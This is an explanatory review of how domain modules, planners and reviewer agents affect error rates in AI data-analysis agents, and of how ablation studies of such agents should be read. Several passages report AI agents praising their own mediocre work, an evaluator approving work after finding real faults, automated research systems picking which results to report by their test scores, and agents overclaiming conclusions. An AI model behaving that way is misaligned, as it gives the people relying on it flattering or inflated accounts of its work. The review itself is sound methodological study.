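# Reliability of AI agents in scientific data analysis: the effect of domain modules, planners and reviewer agents on error rates

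## Agents that analyse scientific data, and the errors they make

An analysis agent is a program in which a large language model writes code to analyse data, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. Researchers have built such agents for cosmology, crystallography, brain imaging, weather diagnosis, clinical evidence and statistics. The agent's language model, called its base model, is often a general-purpose one. The harness around it consists of the prompts, tools and memory, the division into roles, and the rules for retrying and stopping.

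Builders of scientific agents often extend the harness, hoping to make results more reliable. A domain module supplies knowledge of the field, such as documentation, written procedures or ready-made operations. A planner divides the task into steps before or during the work. A reviewer agent is a language model that criticises another agent's plan, code or result and can require changes. Many systems also contain deterministic checks, which are tests in ordinary code that always give the same result for the same input. Any of these parts could reduce errors, have no effect or add new errors, and the effect depends a good deal on the kind of error.

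### One analysis, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a table holds the ninth- and eleventh-grade mathematics scores of 1,000 students, and someone asks how strongly the earlier score predicts the later one. The usual method is to fit a straight line, later score = a + b × earlier score, and report the slope b with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of students to another.

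The agent begins with the request and the location of the file. The model writes a few lines of code that load the table and print its first rows. Other software runs the code and returns the printed text. The model reads this, writes code to clean the data, reads the new output, fits the line, and writes a sentence stating the slope. In *Understanding Agentic AI Systems for Data Analysis*, Wang and Liu consider this an agent because it is free to choose its next action. A fixed script would run the same steps whatever the output looked like.

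*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, represents the process as a sequence (a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R, where a is an action, o the observation returned to the agent, D the state of the data after the action, and R the final result. The observation shows only part of the data, so the agent can miss problems in the rest. Suppose an agent fits a line relating students' scores in two years, and the table marks missing scores with −9, as American federal education surveys do. If 50 students have −9 in both columns, the first five rows may well contain none of them. If the codes stay in, the program treats them as very low scores. If the real scores average 50 in both years, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correct slope is 0.70, the fit returns about 0.89, and the standard error drops from roughly 0.023 to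 0.014. The wrong estimate therefore looks more precise than the right one. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result from code that ran without any visible failure.

Zhou and colleagues divide the work that a harness governs into five stages, and an agent may return to any of them. In the school example they would look like this:

- **Perception:** the agent finds out what the table contains, including the meaning of −9.
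- **Planning:** it settles on an order of work, with cleaning before fitting.
- **Execution:** it runs the code.
- **Verification:** something notices that the lowest score is −9, which no student can have earned.
- **Repair:** the agent goes back to the cleaning step and recomputes everything after it.

A domain module mainly affects perception, where it would explain the code −9, and a planner mainly affects planning. Reviewer agents and deterministic checks are both part of verification, and a repair starts when either one flags a problem.

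*EDM-ARS* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system for a table much like this one, the High School Longitudinal Study of 2009, which followed about 23,500 American students. Its domain module is a handwritten registry of about 95 variables, the missing-data codes and the order of the survey waves. One agent formulates the question and picks the variables, another cleans the data, and a third fits the models. A "Critic" that runs on a stronger base model then approves the work, sends it back or aborts the run. Between the stages, ordinary code rejects a plan whose predictors do not come before the outcome in time, or a cleaned table that still has missing values. Pan and colleagues had planned a blind comparison with papers by human researchers but had not yet run it, so the system is not yet evidence that the design works.

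### Why designers expect the parts to help

A domain module is useful because a base model can handle statistics well and still lack information about a particular file, such as what −9 means in it. Pan and colleagues want this knowledge in code wherever possible, because a model can ignore or misread a prompt. They compare this to a compiler, which rejects an invalid program, whereas a colleague would only ask the programmer to be careful. The registry and the deterministic checks therefore draw on the same knowledge. As a result, researchers running an ablation, in which they remove a part and test the system again, could credit the registry with work that the checks did.

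One argument for using a planner is that models struggle with long tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that models tend to lose coherence as the context window, the text a model can take in at once, fills up. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in data analysis. It contains 68 tasks built from public notebooks, each a chain of about 33 requests in which later requests depend on earlier choices. For example, a model may have to apply a filter, change it, and later restore the original. The best of five models answered 48.45% of the requests correctly on average. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task, and the researchers attributed 52 to 69% of failures to the length of the chain.

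These figures predate stronger models, and even at face value they are better evidence for the diagnosis than for the remedy. The agents lost track of which definitions were in force, and a plan written at the start does not record how definitions change later. A plan can also be wrong, and Anthropic kept its own planner away from technical detail because an early mistake would spread to all later steps.

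Reviewer agents address a different concern, that a model misses mistakes in its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in outside text and in their own output. Most corrected the outside error far more readily, a gap termed the self-correction blind spot. Across fourteen open models the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). In the same experiments, appending the single word "Wait" to the model's output cut the rate by 89.3%. This complicates the case for adding a second agent, because the models could already correct most of these errors when given a one-word prompt.

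When Anthropic used agents to build software applications, rather than to analyse scientific data, the agents praised their own mediocre work. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was easier than making the agents critical of themselves, but it still took several rounds of tuning, because an early version found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. When a better base model arrived, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that the model could handle alone. A finding that a reviewer does or doesn't help therefore applies only to the base model and task difficulty tested.

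### Five classes of error

**Code failure** is the easiest error to notice. *DSAEval* (2026) describes agents that call library functions that do not exist or have since changed. The program stops with an error message, which a harness can return to the model for another try. EDM-ARS allows three such retries in its cleaning stage. But the retry loop checks only whether the code runs. Pan and colleagues had to forbid a command that converts every column to numbers and blanks out any value that does not fit. This command can stop a crash, but it silently erases every column of text categories.

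An agent makes a **wrong settings** error when it chooses the right method but uses the wrong parameters, filters or comparison groups. *BixBench3* (2026) distinguishes this from using a different method. For example, an agent that compares gene activity in treated and untreated cells may set the treated cells as the baseline. The software then reports every increase as a decrease, without any warning.

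**Wrong computation** means the code calculates something other than what its author intended. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a search pattern for a book's year of publication picked up part of its ISBN instead. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without stating which rows belonged together and produced a tidy table of 25 rows, one for every possible pairing. The −9 codes in the school example also cause this kind of error. These errors are silent unless the wrong value breaks a later step.

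**An invalid method** is harder to spot, because the code works as intended but the procedure cannot answer the question. The best-documented example is data leakage. Researchers estimate how well a predictive model will do on new cases by fitting it on one part of the data and testing it on another. Leakage occurs when they develop the model using information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists several causes, including having records from the same patient in both parts of the data. The model can then score well by recognising the patient, but it will do worse on new patients. *fastml* (2026) notes that code with leakage can run without any warning.

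People made this mistake long before agents did. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. In the prediction of civil wars, complex models seemed far better than decades-old logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once the two researchers corrected the errors. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, cites their later count of 648 papers in 30 fields. He expects language models to repeat the pattern because most of the example code they learn from evaluates on the test set, but he does not measure whether they do. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that automate whole research projects. Neither looked at test data during training, but both used test results to choose which experiments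 to report, which inflates the published figure in much the same way.

Leaks also differ in how much they raise a model's score. Roth measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Repeatedly using the test set to pick the best model added about 0.040, while rescaling the data before the split, the textbook example of leakage, added at most 0.005. The Critic in EDM-ARS treats an AUC above 0.95 as a sign of leakage. That rule would catch a gross leak but miss one that lifts a model from 0.80 to 0.84.

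An agent can calculate correctly and still draw **a conclusion that the data do not support**. In the school example, a slope of 0.70 means that students with higher early scores tend to have higher later ones. The agent would be mistaking correlation for causation if it reported that extra tuition that raises a ninth-grade score by ten points will raise the eleventh-grade score by seven. This error is also silent, because no program fails. Estimates of its frequency depend heavily on how researchers count it. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) recorded only the first error in each wrong answer and put conclusion errors at 10.2% in statistical inference tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) recorded every fault in 800 analyses and counted 625 instances of overclaiming.

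Silent errors can outnumber visible ones. Yan and colleagues audited 580 zero-scoring runs of DS-STAR, an agent that verifies its plans as it works, and judged that 405 of them (69.8%) had produced a wrong result that looked normal. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a test on bioinformatics studies, agents also failed mostly in the analysis and seldom by giving no answer. The most common fault was a list of results far longer or shorter than the task required.

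Yan and colleagues also built a system, RADAR, that uses deterministic checks to catch these errors. If a query asks for rows where the country is "United States", but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the check rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If the check has only a partial preview of the column, it lets the query pass because the missing value might be further down. Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405. The two systems differ in many ways, but when the researchers switched off only RADAR's checks, feedback and automatic repairs, its count rose to 377. Among delivered results, faulty transformations such as bad merges fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but choices of the wrong data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A programmer can write a rule against a merge with no key, but judging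 whether the agent picked the right table requires understanding the question, and RADAR leaves that to the language model.

### Completion, score, error rate and variation

Studies of agents report several quantities that are easy to confuse. The completion rate is the share of runs that deliver a result. The error rate is the share of runs, tasks or extracted items that are wrong by a stated criterion. An average score may include partial credit. Run-to-run variation is how much repeated runs of the same task differ. Suppose an agent analyses the school table four times, first without a retry loop and then with one. The correct slope is still 0.70.

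| Run | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | crash | 0.89 |
| 4 | crash | 0.89 |

Completion doubles from 50% to 100%, but the share of correct results stays at 25%. If a crash counts as an error, the error rate is 75% in both columns. If only delivered results count, it rises from 50% to 75%, because two visible failures have become wrong results with no sign of failure. If a grader gave half credit for a complete report with the wrong slope, the average score would rise from 0.375 to 0.625. A designer who reported only completion and average score would be giving accurate figures, but they would suggest an improvement.

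Real results show the same gap between completing a task and getting it right. Yan and colleagues found that DS-STAR produced an output for 96.8% of the 500 tasks in DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, but its mean score was 46.4%. Completion rates can also fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to combine and clean government appointment records and then fit a regression. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it wrote a single script but none when it wrote five scripts in sequence, because it mishandled a file path at the second step. An agent that could read the error message might have recovered, but these models could not run their code and correct it.

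Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and setting. The slopes differed in size and even in sign, and results could vary between identical runs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Most of the spread came from small decisions in data preparation, such as how to sort records or treat missing values. They note that a result that differs from their human analysis is not necessarily wrong.

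Agreement between runs is weak evidence of correctness too. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick out important genes from fixed data, ten times per configuration. The lists were nearly identical from run to run but could still differ from the reference list produced by DESeq2, a standard statistical program for such data. Repetition exposes an error only when some runs avoid it, and a vote among runs helps only when most runs avoid it. In the table above, a majority vote over the four runs with retries would return 0.89.

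## What an ablation study can and cannot show

Yan and colleagues ran an ablation when they switched off RADAR's checks, feedback and repairs and counted its silent errors again. Reviewers of machine-learning papers often ask for such tests. *AblationBench* (2025) found that 48% of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

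In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace part of a system and attribute any change in results to that part. This is sound as long as everything else stays the same. In practice, the result also depends on which other parts were present, how many tasks and runs the researchers used, and what took over the removed part's work.

### Measuring the effect of one module

Suppose an analysis agent has two optional modules. Module A is documentation for the dataset and module B is a reviewer agent. Researchers test all four versions on the same large set of tasks.

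| Version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Neither module | 40% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 22% |
| Both modules | 18% |

The **leave-one-out effect** is the change in error rate when researchers remove one module from the full system. Removing A raises the error rate from 18% to 22%, so A's effect is 4 points. B's is 2 points. The **add-one effect** is the change when they add one module to the bare system, which is 20 points for A and 18 for B. Together, the two modules lower the error rate by 22 points, from 40% to 18%. All four individual effects are correct, but a reader who saw only one type might add them up and estimate the combined effect as about 6 points (leave-one-out) or 38 (add-one).

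The figures disagree because the modules interact, so the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In the school example, documenting the code −9 would prevent the same mistake that a reviewer could catch later. Either module alone prevents most of the errors, so adding the other helps little. In a leave-one-out study, both therefore look almost useless, even though removing both would more than double the error rate.

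When modules form a chain, their leave-one-out effects add up to more than the real improvement. Suppose instead that A finds the right data file and B decodes its unusual format. Neither helps alone, so the error rate stays at 40% with either one and falls to 18% with both. Each add-one effect is zero, and each leave-one-out effect is 22 percentage points. Each module looks indispensable, and the two leave-one-out effects add up to 44 points, twice the real improvement.

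A **full factorial design** can distinguish these cases because it tests every combination of modules. It requires 2ᵏ versions for k modules, so five modules require 32 versions, compared with six in a leave-one-out study. Researchers can summarize the results with the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory that averages a module's effect over all the orders in which the modules could be added. In the documentation and reviewer example, module A lowers the error rate by 20 points if added first and 4 if added second, an average of 12. Module B lowers it by 18 points if added first and 2 if added second, an average of 10. The two averages add up to the full 22-point reduction, but they don't show the effect of removing one module from the finished system. Removing A would raise the error rate by 4 points, although its Shapley value is 12.

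Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, found redundancy of this kind. Their agent translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. It has three tools: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and drafts from a specialised model. Zhang and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these tools on 400 theorems and counted a translation as successful if it compiled and faithfully expressed the original statement. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with Shapley values calculated from their eight scores.

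| Tool | Add-one effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | 41.5 | 24.5 | 32.5 |
| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 | 7.0 |
| Drafts | 4.75 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

A leave-one-out study would have estimated search's contribution at under two points. Zhang and colleagues explain that compiler messages supply much of the same information as search. The add-one effects are probably somewhat too high, though, because the bare version made a single attempt while every other version worked in a loop.

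### The choice of outcome

The Lean results also show that an ablation's findings depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure. Compiler feedback alone raised the share of translations that compiled from 26.25% to 91.5%, and the share that were faithful from 19.75% to 61.25%. Silent errors, meaning translations that compiled but said something different from the original, rose from 6.5% to about 30% of all theorems. Feedback was clearly worth having, but it replaced many compilation failures with silent errors, which an ablation that measured only compilation would have missed.

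*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates processes underground. The additions were semantic search over the documentation, a short cheatsheet, a format checker that the agent could call, and a requirement to pass that checker before finishing. On ten hard tasks, the best version raised the average similarity to a correct file from 0.720 to 0.789.

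Two tasks account for this entire increase. The score on one rose from 0.355 to 0.761 and on the other from 0.541 to 0.825, because the bare agent sometimes produced a file that the simulator could not use and the additions prevented that. On an easier set, the cheatsheet and the checker together reduced the number of outputs whose main error was a missing section from six to three. Outputs whose main error was a wrong value only fell from 12 to 11, and the number of practically perfect files did not rise. The additions mostly prevented a few complete failures, although the average score alone would suggest a general improvement in quality.

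Ho and colleagues tested eight of the sixteen possible combinations on the easier set. They chose the eight so that each module's average effect could be separated from the interaction between any two modules. This takes half as many runs as a full factorial design, but it cannot separate all the pairwise interactions from one another. Semantic search lowered the score by 0.037 on average, and the other three additions changed it by about 0.01 at most. Two of those three share the same format check, so they partly overlap.

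### How many tasks an ablation needs

Most ablations run two versions of a system on the same tasks. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. In one of its comparisons, the two methods had the same outcome on 165 of 200 questions, so only the other 35 could distinguish them, and those split 18 to 17.

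The exact McNemar test uses only these disagreements. If the module made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

Suppose researchers run ten tasks with and without a module. Two tasks fail only without it, and none fails only with it, so the error rate is 20 percentage points higher without the module. If the module had no effect, each of those two tasks would have been equally likely to fail only with it or only without it. Both would then fall in the same direction half the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Five such tasks, all in the same direction, would give 0.06, and six would give 0.03.

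It therefore takes at least six disagreements, all in one direction, to reach the usual threshold. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, conclude that the smallest difference the test can establish on n tasks is 6/n. An X-ray diffraction ablation discussed later used ten cases, so its limit is 60 percentage points. With 48 tasks, the limit is 12.5 points at best. When they simulated the disagreements that real coding agents show on 48 tasks, a true difference had to reach 20.7 points before the test would detect it 80% of the time.

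Smaller effects are easy to miss. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculated that its 60-task comparison had only about an 8% chance of detecting a true improvement on 5% of tasks, and that it would have needed 157 tasks to detect one reliably. A high p-value from such a study is therefore weak evidence that a module has no effect. Srinivasan and Menzies could not statistically distinguish the agents in 40% of the pairs they compared on the 48 tasks, but could confirm that the difference was less than ten points in only about 5% of pairs.

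For scores with partial credit, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the two versions' scores on each task. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a hard task tends to be hard for both versions and the shared difficulty cancels out. Even so, Miller's worked example requires about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time.

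Readers may also use ablation tables to rank the parts, which requires still more data. *YouRA* (2026) describes a research agent. Its developers removed four parts, one at a time, and compared each reduced version with the full system on 30 combinations of base model and task. All four removals lowered the score significantly, but no difference between removals came close to significance. The data support the claim that each part helped but provide very little evidence about which helped most.

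An ablation of many parts also requires many tests, and on average one in twenty tests of a useless part will give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for designing neutron instruments, includes more than a dozen uncorrected tests, so it treats only p-values below 0.001 as confirmation and prints the number of disagreements next to each p-value.

### Repeated runs

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They ran each combination of agent and settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next word,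 did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. An improvement of two or three points between two single runs could easily be chance.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. This sweep ran each combination with one random seed. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, adding memory to tool use seemed to lower the score from 0.284 to 0.180, but across ten seeds the averages were 0.233 without memory and 0.227 with it. The paper's best-known result, that planning has a negative Shapley value (−0.029), also comes from the one-seed sweep. When Liu added planning to tool use across ten seeds, the score fell by only 0.011,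 which was not significant. The evidence that planning does harm is therefore weaker than the Shapley value suggests.

Results on scientific tasks can vary even more between runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and run published specialist models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the information supplied, the reasoning, the instructions to verify, the time limit and the base model, and ran every combination five times on four tasks. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished in some runs and not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations requires about five runs of each.

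*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even with a small p-value, a test on two single runs can correctly describe those runs without showing that the methods differ. For instance, if the model provider has server problems on the day of one run, that run may have worse results on every task.

Repeating runs helps, but ten runs of one task give less information than one run of each of ten tasks. An agent tends to fail a hard task every time, so later runs partly repeat what the first one showed. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this overlap as the share of the variance that is between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. At ρ = 0 the runs are effectively independent, and at ρ = 1 every run of a task gives the same result.

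Suppose each result has variance σ² and there are m runs per task. The sum of one task's results contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets, the **design effect**, is how much the clustering inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. If researchers run 14 tasks ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so their 140 runs carry about as much information as 140/5.5 ≈ 25 independent ones. Treating all 140 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.3.

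Repeating the same 14 tasks more times would hardly help. Because runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the results can never provide more information than 14/0.5 = 28 independent runs. Adding 14 new tasks with ten runs each would bring the total to the equivalent of 51 independent runs.

The correlation ρ varies widely between settings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times and found ρ between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), with ten runs on each of 36 facts, ρ was only 0.077, and the 360 runs gave as much information as about 213 independent ones. For an ablation, the ρ that matters is the one for the differences between the two versions, as defined in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves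 Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). It may be lower than the ρ of the raw scores, because pairing removes the difficulty that both versions share.

Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by following Miller's advice to average the runs of each task first and then calculate the standard error from the task averages. The standard error should also account for groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one dataset. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. The 30 comparisons in *YouRA* may need a similar correction, because they come from three base models working on the same ten tasks.

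### What takes the place of the removed part

Researchers remove components in different ways in ablation studies. *PublicAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions from public data, has separate agents for clarifying the request, finding data, analysing it and writing the report. When its developers removed one, the coordinating agent, or orchestrator, did that job instead. Their ablation therefore compares a specialist with a generalist doing the same work, and does not show what happens when the work is skipped.

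Sometimes removing a component also breaks something unrelated to its purpose. In Liu's study, the tool-use component also contained the command for submitting a final answer. Versions without the component scored close to zero, and part of the large benefit Liu found from tools may be due to the missing command.

An agent's importance score depends on the intervention used to measure it. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several interventions on the same teams of agents: deleting an agent, changing its base model, rewriting its prompt, and asking a language model to predict how the team would do without it. In teams with an orchestrator, deletion concentrated importance on a few agents, because a team can hardly function without its orchestrator. Changing the base model spread importance much more evenly. The predictions were unreliable. On a planning benchmark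 set in Minecraft, they disagreed with real runs in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed.

Lu and colleagues also found that leave-one-out tests identified the most important agents about as well as Shapley values and similar methods, and cost between 2 and 12 times less. Such tests may be enough for a designer looking for the weak spot in a team, but they are not enough to conclude that a part with a small effect is unnecessary, since another part may compensate when it is removed.

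Components with the same name can have different effects depending on how they work. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify their answers had almost no effect on scores, while giving them a tool that compared the answer with the correct solution raised scores on every task. A table of components would list both as "verification", although the tool could not be used in a real analysis, where the correct solution is unknown.

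Some ablation studies remove several parts together, so they measure only the combined effect. The RADAR test did this with checks, feedback and repairs, as did a study of clinical evidence discussed later. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) takes a more informative approach with an agent that carries out simulated science experiments. Its developers removed three groups of parts, both separately and together. For each group, they counted the tasks with the specific error it was meant to prevent, which they had defined before the test. Out of 241 tasks, the number with the target error rose from 4 to 28 without a library of skill instructions, from 0 to 30 without checks on actions, and from 14 to 48 without memory. They ran each reduced system only once, but increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

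### Unequal budgets

A reviewer agent makes extra calls to a language model, and those calls alone might explain an improvement. If the full system makes 30 calls per task and the version without a reviewer makes 15, the version without a reviewer could have used another 15 calls to try the task again. A matched-budget comparison controls for this by giving both versions the same number of tokens, calls or attempts.

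An ablated system can also cost more to run than the full one. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces and tests computer models of cells. When its developers merged the planner with the agent that carries out the plan, success fell from 88.9% to 65.4% and the cost per task rose from $6.30 to $9.80. Higher spending therefore cannot explain the full system's advantage in this case.

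Even when an ablation study matches budgets, it shows the effect only at that budget. Wiedmann and colleagues found that more time raised both completion and scores for their largest open model. With the two smaller models, more runs finished but average scores fell. Testing only one of these models could therefore mislead a researcher about how extra time affects the others.

### Graders and test tasks

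Many ablations rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output. If the judge and the agent use the same base model, they may miss the same errors, and the judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. The judge can also share criteria with a reviewer agent. If the reviewer requires every report to include a limitations section and the judge awards points for one, adding the reviewer will raise the score even if the numbers in the report are as wrong as before.

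Zhang and colleagues faced the first of these problems, because GPT-5.2 both ran their Lean agent and graded its work. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade everything, and counted only the translations that both models accepted. GPT-5.2 was stricter, accepting about 85% as many translations as Gemini when GPT-5.2 ran the agent and about 86% as many when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini ran it, so there is no sign that it favoured its own work. A human expert then agreed with 135 of 138 acceptances, but could see the judges' scores. The expert did not review rejected translations, so the check provides little evidence about how often the judges rejected correct work.

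The choice of tasks can also favour a module. Designers often write domain knowledge after watching an agent fail, and if they test the module on the same failures, it will look better than it is. Ho and colleagues found that an early version of their cheatsheet contained the file names of 13 of the 17 tasks they were using to compare modules. They added an automatic filter for such leaks and set aside ten tasks for the final test. Without these steps, an ablation would have made the cheatsheet's general knowledge of the simulator look more useful than it was, because part of the cheatsheet was specific to the test tasks.

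### Results from one base model

The effect of a module can change direction with the base model. In Liu's sweep, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter version. These were single runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight versions scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so none of the components made a visible difference.

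A ranking of modules from one base model is at best a reasonable guess for another. Wiedmann and colleagues found that with open models, the information supplied to the agent mattered more than anything else they varied, including model size. This is encouraging for domain modules, since the information ranged from the name of the right specialist model to a full recipe for the task. When they switched to Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most and information came second.

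### A checklist for reading ablations

- **Outcome:** Did the researchers measure errors, completion or an average score, and would a silent error show up?
- **Combinations:** Did they test only leave-one-out versions, or also each module alone and in pairs?
- **Tasks:** On how many tasks did the two versions disagree, and in which direction?
- **Runs:** How often did they run each task, and did they average by task before calculating the uncertainty?
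- **Replacement:** What did the removed part's job afterwards, and did anything else disappear with it?
- **Budget:** Could both versions spend the same number of tokens, calls or attempts?
- **Grading:** Does the judge share a base model or criteria with the system?
- **Test tasks:** Did the designers see these tasks, or similar ones, while they were building the module?
- **Base models:** Does the result hold for more than one?

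## Cosmology calculations with and without software documentation

A manual for the software an agent uses is about the simplest kind of domain module, and researchers can test its effect by removing it. Rawat and Flek (2026) did this in *Plausible but Wrong* with CMBAgent, an open-source agent that cosmologists built for their own field. They also gave CMBAgent four research problems in a mode that includes a planner and a plan reviewer, but they didn't remove anything in that part of the study.

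### CAMB and CMBAgent

The software is CAMB, a program that predicts the cosmic microwave background for a given expansion rate, matter density and other parameters. This background is faint radiation from the early universe, slightly warmer in some directions than in others. CAMB's main output is a power spectrum, a curve showing how strong these variations are at each angular scale. Cosmologists label each scale with a number ℓ, where a larger ℓ means a smaller patch of sky. They usually plot D = ℓ(ℓ + 1)C/2π instead of the raw power C.

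This convention is easy to get wrong. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes a CMBAgent run in which the code rescaled values that CAMB had already scaled. The code ran without crashing, but the curve was orders of magnitude too high, and its first peak appeared at about ℓ = 900 instead of near ℓ = 220.

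*Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes CMBAgent, a system of about 30 language-model agents with separate roles. In its one-shot mode, an "engineer" agent writes code, and other software runs it and returns any error message to the engineer. In the planning-and-control mode, a planner first proposes a list of steps, and a plan reviewer criticises it for a set number of rounds. A controller then hands each step to the engineer or to a "researcher" agent that interprets results. An additional agent for CAMB has the program's entire documentation in its prompt, and this copy updates whenever CAMB's developers rebuild the documentation.

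CMBAgent's developers have mostly argued for it with examples of complete work. Xu and colleagues had it estimate cosmological parameters from supernova data, which they call a PhD-level task, and it succeeded on the first run. It also carries out the analyses in Denario, a larger system that goes from a research idea to a finished paper. In *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025), experts graded Denario's papers in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience. The developers had chosen the base models by trial and error rather than by systematic evaluation. *Competing with AI Scientists* describes how CMBAgent, with help from human experts, produced one of the winning entries in a gravitational lensing competition. These are real achievements, but they don't show whether the success came from the manual, the planner or the base model.

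### Fourteen calculations and three systems

Rawat and Flek adapted 14 tasks from the developers' benchmark. The easiest need a single call to CAMB, and the hardest combine several calls and process the results further. Each of three systems attempted every task ten times, for 420 runs in all. One system was a single call to GPT-4o-mini, which had to write a working program without being able to run it. The other two were CMBAgent in one-shot mode, with and without the CAMB documentation.

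Each run had to produce a file containing a curve, which Rawat and Flek scored in three ways:

- **Execution** is 1 if the file has at least two columns of numbers, covers at least 95% of the required range and has at least 95% of the required points. Otherwise it is 0. The numbers themselves can be wrong.
- **Parameter accuracy** compares the inputs in the agent's code, such as the expansion rate, with those in a reference solution. An input that the agent left out counts as completely wrong.
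- **Numerical accuracy** compares the two curves. Half of it is the concordance correlation coefficient, which works like an ordinary correlation but also falls when a curve is too high, too low or stretched. The rest depends on the average percentage error (30%) and on the typical error relative to the height of the curve (20%).

The final score is parameter accuracy times numerical accuracy, or 0 if execution fails. A run with the right inputs but a very inaccurate curve therefore scores close to 0.

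Rawat and Flek also sorted the runs into four groups: code failures, which produced no usable file; wrong parameters, with a parameter accuracy below 0.5; wrong computations, with acceptable parameters but a numerical accuracy below 0.5; and correct runs, which were all the rest. This definition of correct is lenient. A typical temperature spectrum that was 20% too high at every point would still get about 0.9 for numerical accuracy, although cosmologists would not accept an error that large.

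| System | Execution | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 0.09 | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 0.96 | 0.85 |

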